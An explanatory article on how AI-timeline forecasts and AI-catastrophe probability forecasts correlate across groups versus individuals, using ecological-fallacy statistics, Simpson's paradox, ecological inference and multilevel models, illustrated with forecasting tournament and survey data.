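# Between-group and within-group correlations of AI timeline and catastrophe forecasts

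## The two forecasts and the puzzle about how they are related

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most human work at least as well as people. A catastrophe forecast is the probability a person gives to a very bad outcome from AI, such as human extinction. Researchers have collected both for more than a decade. The two forecasts look closely linked when one compares groups but barely linked when one compares individuals.

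In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, the group that expected advanced AI sooner also gave a higher risk of extinction from it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date for advanced AI of 2046 among AI experts (only nine answered that question) and 2060 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The experts put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Within a single group, the pattern is much weaker. Among 59 AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026, the correlation between timelines and risk estimates was −0.25, so the most worried people were often not the ones with the shortest timelines.

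### The forecasts and the people who make them

A person's timeline is usually the year by which that person gives the milestone a 50% chance, and it depends heavily on how the milestone is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the 50% year was 2116. Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability of the "every task" milestone put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. A ten-year difference between two groups therefore means little unless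 both answered the same question in the same form.

Catastrophe forecasts also vary in wording. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, several times their figure for extinction. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which also covers outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

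Most of the data come from AI safety researchers, AI researchers at large, superforecasters, and panels that also include economists and policy specialists. AI safety researchers tend to forecast both early dates and high risks. Presumably many of them chose to work on preventing harm from advanced AI because they already thought the harm likely enough to matter. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers at large in autumn 2023, and 15% of the people contacted took part. The respondents' median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

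Superforecasters earned the label mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved quickly. Hadshar notes that evidence is limited on whether their accuracy extends to AI or to forecasts decades ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

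Economists appear mainly as members of a standing panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make new forecasts every month, and superforecasters answer the same questions. Their timelines reverse the 2022 order. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The panel's experts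 are a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists, so the reversal may partly reflect who is on the panel.

### What a correlation measures

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how consistently two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation expresses each person's timeline as the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average, where the standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread. It does the same for the person's catastrophe forecast, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products over everyone. If timelines are counted in years from now, a person who expects AGI sooner than average and gives a higher risk than average contributes a negative product, so r is negative when shorter timelines tend to go with higher risk forecasts.

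If the correlation r is −1, everyone's answers lie on a downward-sloping straight line, so a person's risk estimate can be calculated exactly from their timeline. If r is 0, a straight line fitted to the answers doesn't help predict one from the other. If r is −0.25, someone whose timeline is one standard deviation shorter than average has a predicted risk estimate a quarter of a standard deviation above average, and timelines account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. One can also compute r across groups by treating each group's average timeline and average risk estimate as a single point. Neither correlation is enough to determine why timelines and risk estimates vary together.

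### Earlier AGI and the expectation of earlier AGI

The puzzle is whether coming to expect AGI in 2030 causes a person to give catastrophe a higher probability. This is easy to confuse with the question of whether AGI in 2030 would be more likely to end in catastrophe than AGI in 2050. Knowing how timing affects the danger would not settle how it affects people's forecasts. Earlier AGI could be far more dangerous without most forecasters taking that into account. Or people could raise their risk estimates whenever they shorten their timelines, even if the timing made no difference to the danger.

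In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) considers how the arrival date of superintelligent AI affects the risk itself. He guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He calls both numbers very uncertain. He then compares the benefit of a year's delay with the other existential risks that accumulate during that year. Natural risks such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, too little to justify hurrying on their own, but he expects new technologies such as synthetic biology to add much more.

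Someone who accepts this calculation should change their risk estimate when their timeline changes. They should put the risk at about 40% if they expect superintelligence in 2032, and lower it to 30% if they switch to 2042. The calculation doesn't describe how people form beliefs, so surveys are needed to find out whether real forecasters reason this way.

### The arithmetic link

Part of the expected correlation requires no opinion about whether speed is dangerous. Many catastrophe questions have a fixed end date, and AGI cannot cause a catastrophe by 2100 unless it exists by 2100:

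P(AGI catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100)

Two people might agree that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2100. If one gives AGI by 2100 a 40% chance and the other gives it 80%, they should put catastrophe at 4% and 8% respectively. The second person's risk forecast is twice the first's, although they disagree only about when AGI will come.

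Some published risk estimates have this structure. Hadshar describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the period to 2070. He gave 65% to it becoming possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of highly capable AI systems, 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% to some deployed systems then seeking power in ways that do enormous damage. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and their product is about 14%. The first figure is a timeline forecast, and raising it to 90% while leaving the others unchanged would increase the product to about 19%.

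This link disappears when respondents estimate the risk given AGI, because their answer no longer depends on how likely they think AGI is. Both people in the example would then answer 10%. Grace and colleagues asked one question in this form. They told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task will exist at some point, and the median probability respondents gave for an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5%. Arithmetic can't explain any correlation between timelines and answers to that question.

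Setting a distant end date may not change the forecasts much either. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI advances will ever cause extinction or disempowerment, and others for the chance within 100 years. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, and both medians were 5%. Evidently the respondents place most of the risk within the next 100 years.

A person's AGI timeline still has some mechanical effect on their catastrophe forecast if the question assumes AGI by one date and asks about catastrophe by another. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who were asked to assume AGI by 2070 gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so the length of the window after AGI clearly mattered to them. Expecting AGI in 2035 rather than 2069 leaves 65 years instead of 31 for things to go wrong before 2100.

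The arithmetic also has less effect as timelines shorten, because the probability of AGI by 2100 cannot exceed 100%. Suppose one person expects AGI around 2033 and gives it a 98% chance of arriving by 2100, while a colleague expects it around 2040 and gives 95%. If both put the risk given AGI at 30%, they should report 29.4% and 28.5%, a difference few surveys could detect. A fixed end date of 2100 therefore produces almost no correlation among people who all expect AGI within a couple of decades, but it can produce a sizeable one when they are compared with people who doubt that AGI will come this century.

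Even between groups, differences in timelines can fail to explain differences in risk forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Their medians for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by the same date were 0.12% and 20%. Dividing the risk by the chance of powerful AI gives roughly 0.13% and 23%, so almost all of the gap comes from what they expect to happen once such AI exists. Their timelines do differ for a more demanding milestone. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

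### Less time to prepare

The other reason to expect a correlation is that an early arrival might itself be more dangerous. Heninger's essay *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022) suggests that people may answer many separate questions from one overall sense of doom. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, commented on the essay that timelines, the speed of takeoff (the climb from AGI to AI far beyond human ability) and the probability of doom "really should be heavily correlated". He was a bit surprised that people's views on them were not more correlated already. He argued that if AGI comes sooner, the world has less time to prepare, to react, and to correct failures and bugs.

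In written rationales from May and June 2026, both optimists and pessimists on the expert panel agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that longer timelines bring more money and researchers into safety and give science more time to produce useful ideas. Takeoff would probably be slower too. Many safety plans rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and constrain stronger ones, and those plans work less well if capabilities jump.

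Researchers disagree about whether short timelines go with fast takeoff. Heninger reads Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as holding that the two tend not to go together, because in a slow takeoff, AI systems short of AGI already speed up research and so bring AGI forward. Someone persuaded by this could have a short timeline and, for the same reason, expect a gentler transition. Kokotajlo accepted this mechanism but thought a different one outweighs it. In his view, the easier AGI is to build, the earlier and more abruptly it arrives. Forethought also expects slower takeoffs on longer timelines. One of its arguments is that improvements in software feed back on AI progress faster than improvements in chip production do, and AI will probably automate the software work first.

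There are also reasons to think short timelines need not mean more danger. Forethought's most convincing one is that the current way of building AI may be unusually safe. Today's models are trained first on human writing, which gives them a detailed representation of human values that later training can build on. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would lack this. AGI that arrives soon will probably be built with present methods, while AGI that arrives late may be built with less safe ones. McAleese points out that alignment research becomes more relevant as AGI approaches, because researchers can then experiment on the kind of system that will matter. On that view, ten extra years at the beginning add less safety than one might expect. Some of the panel's forecasters also expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

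Waiting also exposes the world to engineered pandemics and great-power war, but that weakens the expected correlation only if the forecast question covers catastrophe from any cause. AI researchers are divided on whether faster progress would be better. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one. The answers reflect hopes of benefit as well as fears of harm, so they are only indirect evidence about perceived risk.

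Richard Korzekwa, a co-author of the Grace survey, raised a different doubt in reply to Kokotajlo. He granted that people who expect current research to lead to AGI by default, with little warning, would have both short timelines and pessimism about alignment. But the most pessimistic people also hold beliefs that this view does not explain, such as that warning signs will not change anyone's behaviour. If such beliefs drive much of the disagreement about risk, timelines will predict little of it.

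Kokotajlo can be right about the direction of the effect even if the correlation is weaker than he expected. Suppose everyone in a group accepts McAleese's figure of one percentage point of added risk for each year sooner that AGI arrives. Suppose also that their timelines have a standard deviation of 5 years, and that their other disagreements, about the difficulty of alignment or the competence of governments, add variation to their risk estimates with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of timelines. The correlation between timelines and risk estimates is then r = −5/√(5² + 20²), or about −0.24. It is this weak even though every member of the group would raise their risk estimate by ten points on learning that AGI was coming ten years sooner.

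## How group averages can correlate when individuals do not

Group averages can correlate strongly even when the correlation inside every group is weak, and the two correlations can even have opposite signs. The sociologist W. S. Robinson used this fact in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) to criticise a common practice in his field. Sociologists who wanted to study individuals often had only percentages for districts or states, so they correlated the percentages and drew conclusions about people. Robinson called a between-group correlation of this kind, where the groups are areas, "ecological".

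### Birthplace and illiteracy in 1930

In the 1930 US census, which Robinson used, 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation across individuals between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, but it was only +0.118 because the great majority of both groups could read. Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born people with the percentage of illiterate people across the census's nine geographic divisions and got −0.619. Across the states he got −0.526, though researchers who rechecked the calculation six decades later found that he had used the wrong state figures and that the correct value is about −0.46. Someone who had only the regional percentages could easily have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

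The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born were more literate. Suppose one state is 20% foreign-born, and 8% of its immigrants and 1% of its natives are illiterate. Its overall illiteracy rate is 2.4%. Another state is 2% foreign-born, and 13% of its immigrants and 6% of its natives are illiterate, so its overall rate is 6.1%. In both states an immigrant is seven percentage points more likely to be illiterate than a native, yet the state with more immigrants has less illiteracy.

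Robinson pointed out that the regional percentages don't determine how immigration and illiteracy are related among individuals. They give the share of a division's people who are immigrants and the share who are illiterate, but not the share who are both. The same is true of a forecasting survey that publishes only group summaries. If 30 of a group's 60 members expect AGI before 2035, and 30 put the risk of extinction above 10%, these could be the same 30 people or two entirely different sets of 30.

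### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. In a passage that appears in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer credit the label to Selvin in 1958 and note that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike made the point in 1939.

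A group correlation can mislead about individuals even when both correlations have the same sign. Robinson also correlated race with illiteracy. The percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946 across the nine divisions, but the correlation across individuals was 0.203. Using the division-level figure for individuals would overstate the correlation more than fourfold.

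Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data in which an association in a whole population reverses inside the subgroups (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013, *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*). A researcher who has every individual's answers can still miss it by ignoring which group each person belongs to. The original paradox concerned categories, such as treated and untreated patients, but the same reversal can happen with continuous quantities (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008, *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*). Years until AGI and probabilities of catastrophe are both continuous.

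In a survey that combines AI safety researchers with superforecasters, Simpson's paradox would occur if shorter timelines went with higher risk estimates in the combined sample but with lower risk estimates within each group. If the safety researchers had shorter timelines and higher risk estimates on average than the superforecasters, it would be an ecological fallacy to conclude that the safety researchers with the shortest timelines also gave the highest risk estimates.

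### Splitting a correlation into two parts

One identity about covariance explains both problems. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, r.

Each person's timeline differs from the overall average for two reasons: the person differs from their group's average, and the group's average differs from the overall one. The same is true of their risk estimate. Multiplying the timeline deviation by the risk deviation therefore gives four products for each person. Two of them combine a personal deviation with a group deviation, and these cancel when one adds up a whole group, because personal deviations from a group's average sum to zero. That leaves:

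total covariance = average covariance inside the groups + covariance of the group means

Larger groups count for more in both terms. To turn this into a statement about correlations, one needs to know how much of the variation lies between groups. Let η² (eta squared) be the share of a forecast's variance, the square of its standard deviation, that comes from differences between group means. Write η_T for timelines and η_R for risk estimates. The pooled correlation, which is the correlation across all individuals when one ignores their groups, is then:

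pooled r = (η_T × η_R × between-group r) + (√(1 − η_T²) × √(1 − η_R²) × within-group r)

The between-group and within-group correlations on the right-hand side of this formula do not constrain each other, as emphasised in the documentation for *statsBy*, a function in the R package psych. A between-group correlation of −1 can occur with any within-group correlation. Robinson published a rearranged version of the formula.

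In Robinson's own data, the pooled correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118 and the between-group correlation was negative, so the formula implies that the within-group term was larger than +0.118. The foreign-born were more often illiterate inside the divisions too, so the birthplace figures are not a case of Simpson's paradox. They also contradict Robinson's generalisation that a correlation inside relatively uniform subgroups is "certainly not larger" than in the population at large.

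### A worked example with three groups of forecasters

Suppose three equally large groups have average timelines of 10, 20 and 30 years. The groups give typical extinction risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Risk estimates often differ by factors of ten or more, so it is convenient to work with their base-10 logarithms, which average −1, −2 and −3. Inside each group, timelines have a standard deviation of 10 years and log risks have a standard deviation of 1. (The answers can't follow a bell curve exactly, since nobody can give a risk above 100%, but the arithmetic doesn't require one.)

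The three group averages lie on a straight downward line, so the between-group r is −1. The variance of timelines between groups is the average of 10², 0² and 10², or 66.7. The variance inside groups is 10², or 100. The between-group share is therefore 66.7/166.7 = 0.4. For log risk the two variances are 0.667 and 1, and the share is again 0.4. Both η_T × η_R and the product of the square roots are now easy to calculate:

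pooled r = (0.4 × −1) + (0.6 × within-group r)

| Within-group r | Between-group term | Within-group term | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| +0.25 | −0.40 | +0.15 | −0.25 |

A pooled survey would find a correlation of −0.40 even if the within-group r were 0. If the within-group r were +0.25, colleagues with shorter timelines would tend to be slightly less worried, but the pooled correlation would still be negative, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation would be positive only if the within-group r exceeded +0.67.

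The pooled correlation also depends on whom the survey recruits. Suppose the middle group supplies 80% of respondents and the other two supply 10% each. Less of the variance then lies between groups, and η² falls from 0.4 to about 0.17 for both forecasts. With a within-group r of 0, the pooled r weakens from −0.40 to −0.17, although nobody's beliefs have changed and the group averages still lie on the same line. A pooled correlation from a mixed panel is therefore hard to interpret without knowing each group's share of respondents.

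The identity is exact for means, but forecasting surveys usually publish medians. Robinson thought his formula would hold approximately for medians too. That may be optimistic for risk estimates, where a minority of very high answers can pull the mean far above the median, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

### Why averages correlate more strongly than people

People's forecasts vary for many individual reasons. One person rounds to 50%, another has just read an alarming paper, and a third misunderstands the question. These differences mostly cancel when a large group's forecasts are averaged. If timelines inside a group have a standard deviation of 10 years, the average of 100 randomly chosen members typically misses the group's true average by about one year. Differences between groups do not cancel, so they account for most of the variation among averages even when they are a small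 part of the variation among people.

*Unravelling Ecological Analysis* (Steel, Tranmer and Holt, 2006) compared correlations across individuals in Adelaide with correlations across 1,711 census districts, each with about 450 people aged 15 or over. Only about 5% of the variance in personal income lay between districts. Individual differences accounted for the other 95%, but averaging over 450 people divides that part of the variance by 450, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variance in district averages. The correlation between having a degree and income was 0.339 across individuals and 0.786 across districts. The correlation between manual work and income changed sign, from +0.037 across individuals to −0.549 across districts.

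Averaging inflates the correlation because people in the same group resemble each other in ways that affect both quantities. If people joined groups at random, averaging would shrink the covariance and both variances by the same factor, and the correlation between group averages would tend to match the one between individuals. Steel and colleagues note that random grouping produces no ecological fallacy for statistics such as correlations. Forecasters don't join their groups at random, and their beliefs can influence which group they join.

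Averaging can also weaken a correlation. In Adelaide, the correlation between being a woman and income was −0.287 across individuals but only −0.048 across districts. Women earned less, but every district had roughly the same share of women, so that share could explain little of the difference in income between districts.

Correlations between group averages tend to be larger when the groups are larger. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 when he used states and 0.946 when he merged them into nine divisions. He argued that merging areas usually reduces the scatter in the averages more than it weakens the relation between them. Comparing forecasters in two or three broad camps should therefore show a stronger correlation than comparing the same forecasters, with the same answers, across many specialised communities.

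### What a handful of groups can establish

With two groups, the between-group correlation is always exactly −1 or +1, unless the groups have the same average for either forecast, because a straight line passes through any two points. The comparison of AI experts with superforecasters in the 2022 tournament has only two groups, so the correlation coefficient adds no information beyond which group had shorter timelines and which gave higher risks.

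With only three groups, a strong correlation between group averages can easily arise by chance. If average timelines and average risk estimates were unrelated, and both followed bell curves across groups, a correlation stronger than 0.9 in either direction would still occur about 29% of the time with three groups and about 4% of the time with five. To be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, a correlation must be stronger than 0.997 with three groups, 0.878 with five and 0.632 with ten.

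Surveying more people in each group makes each group's average more precise, but it does little to improve the estimated correlation between group averages because the number of data points stays the same. Steel and colleagues say that the precision of such estimates depends mainly on the number of groups. A study of 3,000 forecasters in three groups has three observations for estimating this correlation.

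Even these calculations assume that the groups are independent. Pollet, Tybur and colleagues criticise studies in evolutionary psychology that correlate averages for states or countries, partly because such units are often not independent. They also warn that a measure may mean different things in different places. Both concerns apply to forecasting. AI safety researchers and AI researchers at large overlap, read some of the same arguments and react to the same new systems. Surveys of these groups also often define AGI and catastrophe differently.

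### Estimating individual relations from group data

Since 1950 statisticians have developed ways to estimate relations among individuals from group data alone, a task called ecological inference, with elections in mind. Officials publish each precinct's vote totals and racial composition, but the secret ballot hides how people of each race voted. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, explain that with two races and two candidates, every precinct adds one equation and two unknowns, so collecting more precincts never provides enough equations to solve for the unknowns. Estimating them therefore requires assumptions.

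One can assume nothing and accept a range of possible answers. Cho and Manski repeat a 1953 example from Duncan and Davis. In Chicago in 1940, there were 33,674 women in domestic service and 27,601 employed nonwhite women. Even if all the nonwhite women were domestic servants, at least 6,073 white women must have been too. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women were therefore in domestic service, while the possible range for nonwhite women was 0% to 100%. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) notes that such bounds are reliable but often too wide to be useful, and narrows them by adding assumptions about the direction of certain associations.

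Goodman's regression, also from 1953, gives a single number. It assumes that people of the same race vote alike, on average, wherever they live. Cho and Manski apply it to two invented precincts, one 30% Black with a 60% Democratic vote and the other 45% Black with a 51% Democratic vote. Under that assumption, the only voting rates that fit both precincts are 18% of Black voters and 78% of white voters choosing the Democrat. The data fit equally well if people in the same precinct vote alike whatever their race, in which case 60% of both races in the first precinct and 51% of both races in the second voted Democratic.

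One could apply Goodman's regression to forecasters by dividing them into those who expect AGI before 2035 and those who don't. Suppose 80% of safety researchers expect it by then and their mean risk estimate is 20%, while for superforecasters the figures are 20% and 5%. Goodman's method implies that people with short timelines give a mean risk of 25% and everyone else gives 0%. The method assumes that superforecasters and safety researchers with the same timeline give the same risk on average, which is close to assuming what the comparison was supposed to find out. If the two groups disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, every safety researcher might say 20% and every superforecaster 5%, whatever their timelines.

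Gary King's method, from *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), combines the bounds with a statistical model. The model lets voting rates differ from precinct to precinct, but in its basic form it treats them as draws from one bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. King acknowledged that no method could be accurate in every instance without individual-level data. Cho and Manski report simulations in which his method and ordinary regression gave nearly identical estimates in the vast majority of cases.

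Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) explain in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* why both methods can fail in the same way. Both require that the way a racial group votes be unrelated to its share of the local population, at least among places that are alike in measured respects. This was false in the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace won more votes in counties with larger Black populations. Hardly any Black voters supported him (0.3% in a survey of the former Confederate states), but White voters supported him more strongly in counties where more Black people lived. Researchers can try to correct for such patterns by adjusting for other facts about each place, but this requires many places that still differ in racial composition after the adjustment.

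Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on data where the true answers were known, and all of them tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted. In a separate simulation, adding one extreme precinct to twenty ordinary ones made a simple regression estimate wrong by more than 40 percentage points, and King's method did only somewhat better. Forecasting studies rarely have even twenty groups, and AI safety researchers may well be an extreme one. The within-group correlation is therefore unlikely to be recoverable from published group averages.

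### Models that separate the two levels

The better option is to use individual answers, which many forecasting surveys have already collected. A multilevel model is a regression for people who belong to groups. It can estimate both relations at once if the researcher splits each person's timeline into the group's average and the person's deviation from it:

log risk = constant + b₁ × (group's average timeline) + b₂ × (own timeline − group's average) + group effect + individual error

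The slope b₁ describes differences between groups, and b₂ differences between colleagues. Software such as mlstats' *Multilevel Descriptive Statistics and Data Preparation* (2026) can prepare the two parts of the timeline variable for such models.

In the three-group example with a within-group r of −0.25, b₁ is −0.1 and b₂ is −0.025. A group whose average timeline is ten years shorter than another's gives a risk ten times as high, while a person whose timeline is ten years shorter than that of someone else in the same group gives a risk about 1.8 times as high. An ordinary regression that ignores the groups would mix the two effects and predict a factor of about 3.5, which is wrong for both comparisons.

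These models require each respondent's group and two forecasts. The simplest version assumes b₂ is the same in every group, although superforecasters might connect timelines to risk differently from safety researchers. With enough respondents, a researcher can check this by letting the slope vary between groups. The estimate of b₁ is as uncertain as any other comparison of a few groups. If only a few members of a group respond, their average may also differ substantially from the whole group's, which distorts the estimate of b₁.

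The slope b₂ helps in testing whether timelines influence risk estimates because it is unaffected by anything that raises every group member's risk estimate by the same amount, such as a shared professional culture. But *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that associations between individuals are automatically closer to the causal truth than associations between groups. For example, if the gloomier members of a group tend to report both earlier dates and higher risks, b₂ will be negative even if neither belief influences the other.

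## Comparisons between groups of forecasters

The evidence that groups with shorter timelines report higher risks consists mostly of published medians. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best single source because several kinds of forecaster answered identical questions in the same months. Most other comparisons are between surveys from different years that used different milestones and different catastrophes.

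### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and people who study existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote rationales, with prizes for good ones.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other participants' answers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* calls the results the first incentivised forecasts of AI timelines from superforecasters. The incentive probably made people take care, though someone who predicts other forecasters' answers well may not be good at predicting what will happen by 2100.

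The main timeline question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster answered 2060 and the median AI expert 2046. The AI experts, whose timeline was shorter, also gave higher median probabilities on both risk questions. Their median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and their median for an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 12%, compared with 2.13%.

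Only nine AI experts gave a date, while 29 gave an extinction forecast. Among superforecasters, between 32 and 34 answered the date question and 88 answered the extinction question, slightly more than the organisers' count of 80 participants. The median date and the median risk therefore come from partly different people, and a few more answers from AI experts could have moved their median date by years.

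The order of the two groups is more reliable than the dates, because AI experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters on other questions. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 46%. A larger survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median chance by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters and 20% among 23 AI experts.

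That follow-up survey also indicated that many participants had no settled timeline for AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or higher, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, which in 2022 meant almost the same date. Among experts of all kinds, the figures were about 36% and 61%.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's AI experts were more worried than its superforecasters, but recruiting AI experts in a different way might have produced a smaller gap.

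### How much of the tournament's gap timing can explain

The tournament asked about both AGI and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so we can check whether the gap in risk is about as large as the gap in timelines. In this table, AGI counts as having arrived once Bostrom has affirmed that it exists.

| By the end of | AGI: superforecasters | AGI: AI experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Ratio |
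|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In every row, the extinction ratio is much larger than the AGI ratio. The two would be equal if the groups disagreed only about when AGI will come. The AI experts thought AGI by 2100 was only 1.2 times as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction by then eight times as likely. The difference in their AGI forecasts leaves a factor of nearly seven unexplained. This factor is rough, because it comes from ratios of medians and only five AI experts answered the AGI question. The follow-up survey's figures of 13% and 20% for AGI by 2070 would explain a factor of about 1.5, still leaving most of the gap.

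The rest of the difference must come from what the groups expect to happen once AGI exists. Timelines could play some part in those expectations if AI experts think an early arrival leaves too little time to prepare. But the medians don't show whether the difference comes from this or from other disagreements, such as how hard it is to control an advanced AI system.

Short-range forecasts support the same conclusion. When the tournament's organisers later compared predictions about the first few years, they found that superforecasters and domain experts had given very similar answers, as had the experts most and least worried about AI. If the more worried forecasters were worried because they expected faster progress everywhere, their near-term predictions should have differed too.

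### Different surveys side by side

Other surveys cover more groups, but each asked different questions. The last row of this table combines two waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Group and date | Respondents | Milestone and median year | Catastrophe and median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 32–34 (date), 88 (risk) | AI passing the four tests: 2060 | Extinction from AI by 2100: 0.38% |
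| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 9 (date), 29 (risk) | AI passing the four tests: 2046 | Extinction from AI by 2100: 3% |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers: 2047 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment: 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | AI able to automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy: 2033 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100: 25% |
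| Panel experts, April–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | AGI for non-physical work, assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists: 2050 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100: 5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the panel's risk figure and the experts' medians for nearer dates, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A newer wave of the AI researcher survey was still unpublished in March 2026. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

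The table appears to support the pattern strongly. The superforecasters had the longest timeline, 38 years from the year of their survey to their milestone, and the lowest risk estimate. The safety leaders had the shortest timeline, seven years, and the highest risk estimate. The other three groups all had timelines of 24 years and risk estimates between those two. If the AI researchers' estimate is taken as 5%, the correlation across the five groups between years to the milestone and the logarithm of the risk is −0.97. Its magnitude exceeds the 0.878 needed for statistical significance with five independent groups.

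The figure deserves much less trust than its size suggests. Three of the five groups have the same timeline, so the result depends on the two at the ends, and differences in question wording widen the gap between those two. The superforecasters' estimate is for extinction alone, the narrowest outcome in the table. The safety leaders' estimate is for the broadest, because their question included permanent disempowerment and did not mention AI as the cause. Panel experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, twice their estimate for one caused by AI. The difference is probably smaller for people who see AI as the main threat, but at least one safety leader attributed most of their estimate to events such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation.

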